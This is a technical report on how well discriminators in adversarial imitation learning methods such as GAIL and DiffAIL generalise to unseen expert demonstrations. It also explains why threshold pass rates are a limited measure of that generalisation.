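# How well adversarial imitation discriminators generalise to unseen expert demonstrations, and how to measure it

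## How adversarial imitation learning trains and uses a discriminator

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from records of a person or machine that already has it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls that person or machine the expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the program to repeat the expert's action in each recorded state. It tends to need a lot of data, because a small mistake takes the program into states that the records do not cover, where it makes more mistakes.

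In adversarial imitation learning, the program learns by practising. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the program's, and the program earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator scores as expert. The program therefore learns about the expert only through this score. But the discriminator usually learns from a handful of recordings, so it may pick up features of those recordings that are not typical of the expert's behaviour.

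### States, actions and occupancy measures

In the cart-pole task, a controller keeps a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state *s* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action *a* is one of the two pushes. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one attempt, and a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method known as GAIL and tested it on nine tasks, including cart-pole. On cart-pole, random pushes scored about 19 and the expert scored 200. The expert was a policy that Ho and Ermon had trained beforehand on the task's true reward.

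The occupancy measure of a policy describes where it spends its time:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over time steps *t*, and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. In cart-pole, a skilled policy's occupancy is concentrated where the pole is nearly vertical and the corrections are small, while a poor policy's occupancy is spread over large angles. Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy d_E has reproduced the expert's policy.

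Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching is useless in practice. With a finite set of demonstrations, the recorded occupancy is zero for nearly every state-action pair, so a policy that matched it exactly would have to avoid every pair not in the demonstrations. They wanted a softer measure of mismatch, which a classifier provides.

### The training loop

GAIL starts from a set of demonstrations and an untrained policy, then repeats four steps.

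1. Run the current policy in the environment and store the state-action pairs that it produces.
2. Update the discriminator D, which takes a pair and returns a number between 0 and 1. The update pushes that number up on expert pairs and down on policy pairs.
3. Compute a reward for each policy pair from D's output.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

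The discriminator update uses the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for a two-class classifier. The loss is −log D for an expert pair and −log(1 − D) for a policy pair. For example, an expert pair has a loss of 0.11 if D scores it at 0.9 and 2.30 if D scores it at 0.1. In each round, Ho and Ermon take one gradient step on D and then one policy step, using an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at once. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a version that makes several passes over the data before each policy update. In Santana's illustration, D's score is initially 0.9 for the expert and 0.3 for the policy. The policy improves until its score reaches 0.7, and retraining D lowers that score to 0.5.

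Together, the two updates pursue a single objective from opposite sides:

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))]

Here E denotes an average over expert pairs or over policy pairs. Ho and Ermon add a term that keeps the policy's choices random, but they switched it off for all but one task. The objective does not include the task's true reward.

Researchers do not agree on which class should be labelled 1. Ho and Ermon gave high values to the policy and had it minimise log D as a cost, and *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) keeps that order. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, define D as the probability of "expert", and Santana says most modern implementations do the same. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) uses 1 for the learner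 and −1 for the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, mix the two orders, because their objective treats the policy as 1 but their reward formulas make sense only if the expert is 1. A score of 0.9 on an unseen demonstration is therefore a success under one labelling and a bad failure under the other. From here on, 1 means expert and 0 means policy. Converting a result from the reverse order means replacing D with 1 − D, which flips the sign of the logit.

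### What the best possible discriminator computes

Hold the policy fixed and consider a single pair. It contributes d_E log D + d_π log(1 − D) to the objective. Setting the derivative, d_E/D − d_π/(1 − D), to zero gives the optimal score:

D*(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

The same result is the first proposition in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the two-network scheme that GAIL adapts. In terms of the logit it becomes

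log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(d_E / d_π)

If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the policy does, the pair scores 0.75 and its logit is log 3, about 1.10. *DexDICE* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate a ratio like d_E/d_π from D/(1 − D), for a method that learns only from stored data.

In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. Ignoring discounting, half of the expert's moves are "1 to 2" and half are "2 to goal". Half of the policy's moves are "1 to 2", a quarter are "2 to 1", and a quarter are "2 to goal". The optimal scores are therefore 0.5 for "1 to 2", 2/3 for "2 to goal" and 0 for "2 to 1". The move from 1 to 2 gets only 0.5, even though the expert makes the same move, because D compares the expert with the current policy rather than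 measuring behaviour on an absolute scale.

The logit formula also assumes that the classifier receives equal numbers of expert and policy samples. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) derives the general case, which adds the logarithm of the ratio of expert to policy samples to every logit. With nine policy samples for each expert sample, all logits fall by log 9, about 2.2, and a pair that the expert and policy visit equally often scores 0.1. Orsini and colleagues fill half of each batch with expert samples and half with policy samples. Ho and Ermon average the two classes separately, which has the same effect. Santana's pseudocode pools the two data sets before drawing batches, so its scores shift whenever the sets differ in size.

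Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal, so the policy that minimises the objective has the expert's occupancy measure. D* is then 1/2 on every pair that the policy or the expert visits.

### From score to reward

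Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split the method into estimating the ratio d_E/d_π and turning that ratio into a reward. Four reward formulas are common. Two are GAIL's own and log D. The third is the plain logit, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL). The fourth is FAIRL, which *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) presents as a one-line change to AIRL. If D is optimal, each formula leads the policy to reduce a different divergence from the expert. In the table, *h* is the logit and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of its two arguments.

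| Surrogate reward | Formula in D | Formula in h | Divergence | Reward at D = 0.1 | at D = 0.5 | at D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | log(1 + e^h) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| AIRL | log D − log(1 − D) | h | KL(policy ‖ expert) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| log D | log D | −log(1 + e^(−h)) | one without a name | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| FAIRL | −h · D/(1 − D) | −h · e^h | KL(expert ‖ policy) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.78 |

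The GAIL, AIRL and log D rewards all increase with the discriminator's score. FAIRL gives its highest reward to state-action pairs that the policy visits somewhat more often than the expert, and it steeply penalises pairs that the expert visits much more often. In their first large experiment, Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL did much worse than the other rewards, and they suspect that its exponential term is the cause.

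The sign of the reward also matters. GAIL's reward is always positive, so a policy can collect more of it by making an episode last. In the three-state example, with γ = 0.99, the expert's direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, even though the discriminator is optimal for that policy. Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop without falling, using no demonstrations and with D fixed at 0.5 for every pair. The policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. A reward of log D is always negative, so it encourages the policy to end the episode early.

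Their remedy is to learn a reward for the "absorbing" state that follows the end of an episode, so that stopping can be penalised or rewarded. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents, found that GAIL's reward had a large advantage on tasks with variable episode length, but that the advantage disappeared once they added the absorbing state. Wang (2021) reports in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* that the positive logarithmic reward works well on typical continuous-control tasks. Given Orsini and colleagues' result, some of that success may come from the bonus for staying alive.

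### Few demonstrations, constantly renewed policy data

The discriminator receives far more state-action pairs from the policy than from the expert. Each of Ho and Ermon's expert trajectories held about 50 pairs, and their smallest cart-pole data set was a single trajectory. On that task, the policy produced 5,000 new pairs in each of 300 rounds, or 1.5 million in all. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the smallest data set held about 200 expert pairs, and the policy produced 25 million.

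Demonstrations are scarce because they take an expert's time and GAIL does not query the expert during training. Researchers also subsample them. Kostrikov and colleagues, following Ho and Ermon, keep only every twentieth step because behavioural cloning competes well with GAIL when given full trajectories. The policy's data must be collected again after each policy update, because D* compares the expert with the current policy and the update changes d_π. Some later methods reduce the number of environment interactions by keeping old samples in a replay buffer, so D compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. Kostrikov and colleagues do not correct for this mismatch and report that the method still works well.

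Ho and Ermon's cart-pole runs used each expert pair in 300 discriminator updates and each policy pair in one. Methods with a replay buffer often update the discriminator after every environment step, so they reuse expert pairs even more. An update that draws 256 expert samples from a set of 200 pairs uses each pair more than once on average.

The formula for D* assumes unlimited data from both the expert and the policy. With 50 expert pairs and a continuous state space, the policy will almost never reproduce a recorded pair exactly. A flexible enough network could then score all 50 near 1 and every policy sample near 0, bringing the training objective arbitrarily close to its maximum. The objective does not directly constrain the score of any other pair. *Generative Adversarial Networks* makes the related point that D does not need to be defined where neither distribution has any mass. A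 new demonstration from the same expert consists almost entirely of pairs outside the training data, so its score depends on how the network interpolates between the training samples. Kostrikov and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues both warn that the discriminator can overfit.

### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Writers on imitation learning use the word for at least three properties, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

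This report is mainly about whether the discriminator D scores new demonstrations from the same expert as it scores those in its training set. *DiffAIL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training discriminators on four trajectories and then scoring 36 more from the same expert policy. Since the expert and the task stay the same, a drop in the score suggests that D depends on its particular training sample.

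A discriminator's score may not hold for a different demonstrator or for a robot with different physics. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to recover rewards that still work when the environment's dynamics change. Orsini and colleagues note that human demonstrators sometimes pause before acting, and they found that the best training choices for human demonstrations were not always the best for machine-generated ones. A low score on another expert's demonstrations is not necessarily a fault. If the aim is to copy one driver, it may be correct for the discriminator to give a second driver's style a low score.

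Generalisation can mean that the trained policy acts well in states that the demonstrations did not cover. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the word this way when they list handling unseen situations as a benefit of imitation learning. A policy's return is weak evidence about its discriminator. In the Hopper run, training with a constant score of 0.5 still produced a policy with a third of the expert's return, although that score is the same for old and new demonstrations and contains no information about the expert.

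## The DiffAIL test on held-out expert trajectories

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether a discriminator recognises new demonstrations from the same expert. They measured the share of state-action pairs from the 36 held-out trajectories that scored at least 0.5. This share was 82% to 91% for GAIL's discriminator, depending on the task, and 93% to 99% for the discriminator in their own method, DiffAIL.

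An ordinary discriminator might give a low score to expert-level behaviour that differs slightly from its demonstrations, so the policy would lose reward for acting well. To address this concern, DiffAIL replaces the classifier with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, because such models are good at capturing how a whole data set is distributed.

### How the diffusion discriminator scores a pair

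GAIL's discriminator turns a state-action pair into a single number, the logit *h*, and a sigmoid converts it to a score between 0 and 1, D = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The network can use any feature of the pair that separates the expert from the policy.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. To guess which part of a corrupted sample is noise, it has to know what clean samples usually look like, so it makes larger errors on unfamiliar data. DiffAIL turns the size of that error into a score:

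1. Write the state and action as one list of numbers, *x*. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the list has 17 state entries and 6 action entries.
2. Pick a noise level *t* from 1 to 10, and draw a random number from the standard normal distribution for each entry of *x*. These numbers form the noise ε.
3. Mix the two: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The fixed coefficient ᾱ_t shrinks as *t* rises, so higher levels contain more noise.
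4. Give x_t and *t* to the network, which predicts ε.
5. Compute the squared error L between the true and the predicted noise, and set D = exp(−L).

A perfect prediction gives a score of 1. An error of 0.1 gives 0.90, an error of 1 gives 0.37 and an error of 3 gives 0.05.

Training uses GAIL's cross-entropy loss. For an expert pair, −log D equals L, so the expert term is ordinary diffusion training. For a policy pair, the loss is −log(1 − e^(−L)), which falls as L grows, so the network learns to denoise the policy's behaviour badly. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024), which builds a related discriminator for demonstrations without actions, explains why the policy term is needed. If the model were trained only on expert data and then frozen, a policy could find states that are easy to denoise but look nothing like the expert's.

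The same work contrasts GAIL's single logit with the many noise values a diffusion discriminator must predict (23 on Walker2d). A classifier can succeed with one feature that happens to separate the two data sets, whereas a denoiser has to model every entry of the state-action pair. This is a plausible reason for better generalisation, but the held-out test does not isolate it from the other differences between the two methods.

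### Protocol and results

The test covers four simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. Each has a data set of 40 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps. The data sets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant came from the public code of ValueDICE, another imitation method. For Hopper, Wang and colleagues trained an expert for a million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded 40 runs.

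The DiffAIL paper trained GAIL and DiffAIL on four trajectories per task with five random seeds, using SAC to update the policy. It then scored all 36,000 pairs in the other 36 trajectories. The table gives the pass rates, their spread over seeds, and the approximate number of pairs that failed.

| Task | GAIL pass rate | DiffAIL pass rate | GAIL failures | DiffAIL failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
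| Hopper | 83.3% ± 1.2% | 92.8% ± 2.5% | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| HalfCheetah | 83.8% ± 0.9% | 94.5% ± 0.6% | 5,800 | 2,000 |
| Walker2d | 90.5% ± 0.8% | 96.1% ± 0.6% | 3,400 | 1,400 |
| Ant | 81.7% ± 1.6% | 98.8% ± 0.1% | 6,600 | 430 |

DiffAIL has the higher pass rate on every task, by a margin several times the spread between seeds. The gap is largest on Ant, where GAIL's discriminator failed about fifteen times as many pairs as DiffAIL's. Wang and colleagues do not say whether each seed used a different set of four trajectories. If all seeds shared one set, the spread reflects the randomness of training but not the effect of which demonstrations were chosen.

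Wang and colleagues caution that a suitable metric is hard to choose. In theory, D converges to 0.5 everywhere, which would make a threshold of 0.5 meaningless. They argue that in practice training stops before this point and the discriminator often overfits the demonstrations, so they settled on 0.5 as a simple criterion. Their replay buffer is another reason to expect scores above 0.5, because it contains samples from earlier, usually worse policies, which are easier to tell from the expert's.

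Their other caveat is that all the trajectories for a task came from the same trained policy and may therefore be very similar, which they suggest is why GAIL did reasonably well. A running robot also repeats much the same stride many times in 1,000 steps, so 36,000 pairs amount to far fewer than 36,000 independent trials. The training sets were fairly large, too. Wang and colleagues do not mention dropping any steps. If they kept them all, four trajectories supplied 4,000 expert pairs, compared with about 200 from four of Ho and Ermon's thinned trajectories. The test is therefore mild, and the pass rates could be lower with sparser demonstrations.

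### No scores for training or policy data

Wang and colleagues report no pass rates for the four training trajectories, so readers can't calculate the generalisation gap from their results, although the remark that discriminators often overfit suggests there is one. GAIL's discriminator for Ant passed 81.7% of new pairs. If it passed 100% of its training pairs, that would indicate substantial overfitting. If it passed only 82% of them, it generalised almost perfectly, and its pass rates reflect uncertain classification of expert data in general, as one would expect when the policy closely matches the expert.

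The DiffAIL paper also gives no pass rates for policy samples, so we can't tell whether its discriminator gives higher scores to all behaviour, good or bad. In a separate experiment, DiffAIL's rewards tracked the true returns more closely than GAIL's did, which is evidence against the extreme case where the discriminator scores everything alike.

### The cut-off is a fixed denoising error

The threshold of 0.5 also works differently in the two methods. For DiffAIL, exp(−L) ≥ 0.5 means that L is at most ln 2, or about 0.693. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive this cut-off and object that a fixed error may not match the real boundary between expert and policy behaviour. Their own method, DRAIL, gives the network a label along with each pair, either "expert" or "agent". It computes the denoising error under each label and sets

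D = σ(L_agent − L_expert)

where σ is the sigmoid function. A pair passes if the network denoises it at least as well under the expert label as under the agent label, however large the two errors are.

For an ideal discriminator, ln 2 would be the correct boundary. Substituting D = exp(−L) into the formula for the optimal score gives L* = log(1 + d_π/d_E), which equals ln 2 exactly where the expert and the policy visit a pair equally often. The objection therefore applies to real networks, which can always raise L by predicting badly but cannot lower it to zero, because part of the noise is unpredictable. If the lowest achievable error on some expert pairs is above ln 2, those pairs will fail the test even if the policy never goes near them. A sigmoid classifier avoids this problem because adding a constant to all its logits moves the boundary.

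How strict the cut-off is depends on whether L sums or averages the squared errors over the entries of the pair, which Wang and colleagues leave unclear. They define L as a squared norm, which is a sum, but in their appendix they call it a "noise mse loss", and a mean squared error is normally an average. On Walker2d, a useless network that always predicts zero noise has an expected squared error of 1 per entry, so its expected L is 1 if the errors are averaged and equals the number of entries if they are summed.

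- If L is a sum, the useless network has an L of about 23 and a score of about 10^(−10). To pass, a pair needs an average error of at most 0.03 per entry.
- If L is a mean, the useless network has an L of about 1 and a score of about 0.37. To pass, a pair needs an average error of at most 0.69 per entry. With a single draw of noise, about one pair in seven would pass by luck.

The mean seems more likely. At the lowest noise levels, a network can barely distinguish the noise from ordinary variation in the data, so an average error of 0.03 on 96% of new pairs would be remarkable. With the mean, however, the cut-off is lenient, because the network only has to explain about 31% of the variance of the noise. Some of DiffAIL's advantage could then come from where the cut-off falls on its scale.

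The score also depends on the noise level and the random draw, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they combined scores across levels and draws in the held-out test. During training they draw one level and one noise sample per pair. For the reward they average −log(1 − D) over all ten levels. The method of combining can decide whether a pair passes. For example, a pair with an error of 0.1 at one level and 2.0 at another has scores of 0.90 and 0.14. Averaging the scores gives 0.52, so the pair passes. Averaging the errors first gives 1.05 and a score of 0.35, so it fails. If one of the two levels is picked at random, the pair passes half the time.

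### Each discriminator faced a different policy

Each discriminator's scores are relative to a different policy, and the two policies differed a lot, at least in the experiments with a single demonstration, for which Wang and colleagues tabulate the best returns. On Walker2d, the expert's return was 6,717, while DiffAIL's policy reached 6,292 and GAIL's only 1,943. A poor policy is easy to tell from the expert, so the discriminator can give expert data high scores without learning much detail. GAIL's discriminator also had its best pass rate, 90.5%, on Walker2d. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four tasks and the pass rates come from runs with four demonstrations rather than one.

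DiffAIL's policies must also have behaved differently from the expert on HalfCheetah and Ant, where their returns were about a fifth higher than the expert's. The effect of this difference on the pass rate is hard to predict. A fairer comparison would train both discriminators against the same policy data.

The two methods may also have received unequal tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned DiffAIL's gradient penalty, a loss term that discourages abrupt changes in the discriminator's output. They used a weight of 0.1 on HalfCheetah and Ant, 0.001 on Walker2d and no penalty on Hopper, where DiffAIL had its lowest pass rate and its widest spread between seeds. They do not list the penalty settings for GAIL, so some of the difference between the methods may come from regularisation rather than the diffusion model.

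### Related experiments since 2024

Wang and colleagues published DiffAIL at the AAAI conference in 2024, and no one appears to have replicated the held-out test since. Anyone attempting to do so would first have to determine the diffusion model's learning rate, which is 0.00003 in the paper's text but 0.0003 in its table of settings.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *SD2AIL*. They based their set-up on DiffAIL, used the same 40-trajectory data sets and trained on 1, 4 or 16 trajectories, which left at least 24 unused for each task, but they did not score the unused trajectories. They used the diffusion model to generate artificial expert pairs and added the best to the discriminator's training data, at a ratio of seven artificial pairs to one real pair.

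To select those pairs, Li and colleagues accept a generated pair if its score, averaged over the ten noise levels, exceeds the current mean score of the real demonstrations. They used this threshold instead of 0.5 because they wanted one that starts low and rises during training. Their choice suggests that a score of 0.5 changes meaning during training, in which case a pass rate would depend on when training stopped.

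Lai and colleagues retrained DiffAIL on six tasks, including maze navigation, object manipulation and car racing. They report that DRAIL's policies outperformed DiffAIL's on five of the six, but they do not report how the discriminators scored unseen expert data. Their version of DiffAIL uses 1,000 noise levels instead of the original 10, and a different schedule for how much noise each level adds, so the denoising errors of the two versions are not directly comparable.

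Lai and colleagues plot what discriminators learn in a toy problem where the state and the action are one number each. The expert's actions follow a discontinuous sine wave with a little noise. GAIL's discriminator gave high scores in a narrow region around the demonstrations and offered little guidance elsewhere, which they describe as severe overfitting. DRAIL's scores declined gradually with distance from the demonstrations. The plots support the idea that a diffusion model can generalise better than a plain classifier, but they include no held-out pass rate and show DRAIL's labelled discriminator rather than DiffAIL's.

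*KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball, probes a GAIL discriminator in another way. It takes expert transitions from a validation set and varies only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned that experts stay close to the ball. Yet its accuracy during training was only 55–60%, and its loss of about 0.68 was close to the 0.693 of a discriminator that scores everything at 0.5. A pass rate would probably have missed what it had learned, because small shifts around 0.5 would have decided most of the results.

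The policy trained with this discriminator still played badly. One possible cause, according to the researchers, is that the discriminator separated expert from policy by the size of the action alone, since the expert's actions ranged over ±0.2 metres per second and the policy's over ±1.0. Such a discriminator could correctly classify nearly every new demonstration from the same expert because the expert always moves slowly.

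## What a threshold pass rate can and cannot show

Whether a pass rate is good depends on the target, and researchers disagree about what share of unseen expert demonstrations should pass. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, wanted about half to pass. Wang and colleagues wanted as many as possible, and Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, wanted all of them. The 82% pass rate of GAIL's discriminator on Ant is no sign of overfitting by Tucker and colleagues' standard, but by Xu and Denil's it means the discriminator wrongly rejected nearly one expert pair in five.

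### Three targets and the reasons for them

Tucker and colleagues tested their discriminator on new trajectories from the expert policy that had produced its training data. They write that the false positive rate should ideally be 50% and that any excess indicates overfitting. An overfitted discriminator rejects unseen demonstrations, so a "false positive" here must be an expert sample that the discriminator attributes to the imitating policy, and a rate above 50% means a pass rate below 50%. The target makes sense if the discriminator's job is to tell two sources apart. Once the imitating policy behaves exactly like the expert, no classifier can do better than guessing, which is right half the time.

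Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, argues for a similar target for image-generating networks. Half of each training batch is fake, so a discriminator that rates all the samples as equally realistic should give each a score of 0.5. As the fakes improve, the scores of real images should fall from 1 towards 0.5. Standard training does not ensure this, because the generator's update raises the scores of fakes without directly lowering those of real images. Jolicoeur-Martineau addresses this by scoring each real image relative to a fake one. Without this change, an imitation discriminator may keep giving expert demonstrations high scores even when the policy has become good.

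A result near 50% does not prove that the policy is good, because a weak or restrained discriminator can produce the same figure as an excellent policy. *KlaskTron-IL* reported a result near 50%, but its policy played badly. It had frozen the discriminator whenever its accuracy on policy samples exceeded 75%, to keep training stable.

Wang and colleagues treat the discriminator as a detector of expert-like behaviour, which should give high scores wherever the expert goes and low scores everywhere else. A new demonstration should then pass however good the policy is. Li and colleagues take the same view when they define the discriminator's error on a demonstration as 1 − D and replay the demonstrations with the largest errors more often. A score of 0.5, the theoretical value at the end of training, is a large error by that definition. Yet both groups use a version of GAIL's loss, which trains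 the discriminator to distinguish the expert from the current policy.

Xu and Denil want the discriminator to recognise success, whoever achieves it, because they argue that users of imitation learning usually want the task done rather than a perfect copy of the expert. On this view, demonstrations are examples of success, and the policy's attempts are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. GAIL instead labels all of those attempts as negative. According to *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), if the policy is perfect, the discriminator can reduce its loss only by fitting incidental details of the demonstrations, and the policy's successes may eventually earn as little reward as its failures.

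Xu and Denil's solution is to estimate the loss on failures without knowing which attempts failed. Let η be the share of successes in the policy's data, and let R be the average loss when every sample in a group has the label 0. If the policy's successes resemble the demonstrations, then

(1 − η) · R_failures = R_policy − η · R_expert

The right-hand side can be computed from only policy data, demonstrations and a value for η. With unlimited data, the discriminator that minimises the resulting loss is D = η · d_E/d_π, as long as this does not exceed 1. Suppose the policy behaves like the expert 90% of the time and fails in some obvious way otherwise. GAIL's optimal discriminator scores expert behaviour at 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.53. Xu and Denil's optimal discriminator scores it at 1 if η is correctly set to 0.9, so every demonstration passes by a wide margin.

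The score depends on η, however. If η stays at 0.5, the score in this example is only 0.56 and returns to 0.5 once the policy matches the expert. Xu and Denil acknowledge that η should rise as the policy improves, but they fix it at a value chosen by trial and error.

### The pass rate of a perfect discriminator

For GAIL's loss, it is possible to calculate what pass rate a perfect discriminator would have. The optimal score d_E/(d_E + d_π) is at least 0.5 exactly where the expert visits a pair at least as often as the policy does. Call this set of pairs A. The expert's pass rate is the share of its behaviour that falls in A, and the policy's pass rate is the share of the policy's behaviour that does. Subtracting one from the other gives

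expert pass rate − policy pass rate = Σ_A (d_E − d_π)

Every term in this sum is zero or positive. Since d_E and d_π each add up to 1 over all pairs, the expert's surplus inside A must equal its deficit outside A. The sum is therefore half of the total absolute difference:

Σ_A (d_E − d_π) = ½ Σ |d_E − d_π| = TV(d_E, d_π)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. No set gives a larger difference than A, because adding a pair to A adds a negative term and removing a pair never increases the difference. For continuous states and actions, integrals replace the sums.

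Statisticians know this result in several forms. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting classifier mistakes, proves that the two error rates of the best possible test add up to 1 − TV. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the best classifier's overall error as ½ − ½TV and calls the result folklore. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) states that the difference between the two pass rates cannot exceed TV for any classifier at any cut-off. The difference measured for a real discriminator on fresh samples can therefore be smaller than TV, but it can exceed TV only through sampling error.

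Rearranging the identity shows that a perfect discriminator's expert pass rate equals the total variation distance between the expert and policy distributions plus the policy's pass rate. Both terms depend on the policy, so an expert pass rate reported alone cannot separate the quality of the discriminator from the quality of the policy it was trained against.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the expert's behaviour is a single number drawn from N(0, 1) and the policy's is drawn from N(δ, 1), so δ measures how far the policy is from the expert. The optimal logit for a value *x* is δ(δ/2 − x), and a sample passes if *x* is at most δ/2, the midpoint between the two means. The expert's pass rate is therefore Φ(δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *z*.

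| Policy's distance δ | Expert pass rate | Policy pass rate | Difference (TV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38.3% |
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0% |

The discriminator is perfect in every row, and its pass rate on expert samples falls by 30 points only because the policy improves. A researcher who tracked only this rate during training might wrongly conclude that the discriminator was overfitting.

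An imperfect discriminator can also have the same pass rate as a perfect one. At δ = 2, the correct boundary is 1. A discriminator that models the expert too narrowly might place it at 0.5 and pass only 69.1% of expert samples. A perfect discriminator has the same pass rate against the better policy at δ = 1. The comparison between GAIL and DiffAIL is ambiguous in the same way because their discriminators were up against different policies.

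### Low pass rates without overfitting

Because the two distributions in the normal example are symmetric, the expert's pass rate approaches 50% from above, which seems to support Tucker and colleagues' target. Suppose instead that there are only two possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Expert | Policy | Optimal score | Passes at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.46 | no |

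The perfect discriminator passes only outcome A, and therefore only 40% of expert samples. It is computed from the true probabilities, so it has no training sample to overfit, but under Tucker and colleagues' rule its false positive rate of 60% indicates overfitting. The discriminator rejects the expert's most common behaviour because the policy produces it slightly more often.

The rule can also miss overfitting. A discriminator that passes all of its training demonstrations but only 70% of new ones has overfitted, even though 70% is well above 50%.

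The same example contradicts a principle in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020), which uses a discriminator to monitor a robot and stop it before it fails. The principle is that an optimal discriminator gives every expert action a score of at least 0.5, even if the policy is still imperfect, so a lower score is a sign of failure. This is true if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the policy visits that state no more often than the expert does. In the two-outcome example, both the expert's and the policy's actions vary, and the rule would raise an alarm on 60% of the expert's own samples.

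Ablett and colleagues' system stops the robot only after a run of scores below 0.5, which would reduce false alarms considerably. In the example, five low scores in a row would have a probability of about 8% if successive outcomes were independent. The system uses a human supervisor's responses to make the required run longer after a false alarm and shorter after a missed failure, so the supervisor can compensate for some of the errors of a fixed cut-off.

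How far the pass rate falls depends on the kind of mistake the policy makes. Consider two policies that both differ from the expert by a total variation distance of 0.1:

- One policy never does something that the expert does 10% of the time, and does the expert's usual behaviour instead. The usual behaviour scores 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, so only the missing 10% passes.
- The other policy copies the expert 90% of the time and does something useless in the remaining 10%. All expert behaviour scores 1/1.9, or 0.53, so 100% of it passes.

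Both discriminators are perfect and both policies are equally far from the expert, yet the pass rates are 10% and 100%. More generally, a perfect discriminator's expert pass rate can lie anywhere between the total variation distance (TV) from policy to expert and 1. This range widens as the policy improves.

An experiment by Michel and Näf matches the case of a policy that omits some expert behaviour. They drew samples of 12 numbers from two distributions. The first was a standard normal distribution, and the second was the same except that 1% of its samples came from a cluster shifted by 3 in two of the 12 numbers. If the first distribution is the policy and the second is the expert, the policy lacks one rare manoeuvre. A perfect discriminator would score ordinary expert behaviour at about 0.497 and pass only 2.7% of expert samples.

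Michel and Näf trained a random forest classifier to tell the two distributions apart. At a cut-off of 0.5, it passed 48.5% of samples from the distribution with the cluster and 48.8% from the other, so it appeared to have learned nothing (p = 0.65). At a cut-off of 0.7, it passed 75 of 10,000 samples from the first and 13 of 10,000 from the second (p = 0.0009). The forest had detected the rare cluster, but its small errors on ordinary samples hid this at 0.5. In imitation learning, a discriminator like this one would provide useful information about the missing skill even though its expert pass rate looked like guessing.

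### Faults of the cut-off itself

A discriminator that gives every sample a score of 1 has a perfect pass rate, although it has learned nothing. One that passes each sample with probability 0.5 meets Tucker and colleagues' target of 50%. In both cases, the policy's pass rate would equal the expert's, which would reveal the problem. Xu and Denil guard against the constant discriminator by also testing on held-out failures, which should not pass.

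The pass rate also does not measure how far a score lies from the cut-off. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as passes, but GAIL's reward is 0.71 for the first and 4.61 for the second. A score of 0.49 counts as a failure, although its reward is 0.67, almost the same as for 0.51. If the training demonstrations scored 0.99 and new ones scored 0.51, both sets would have a pass rate of 100%, but the policy would earn more than six times as much reward for reproducing a training demonstration as for equally expert new behaviour.

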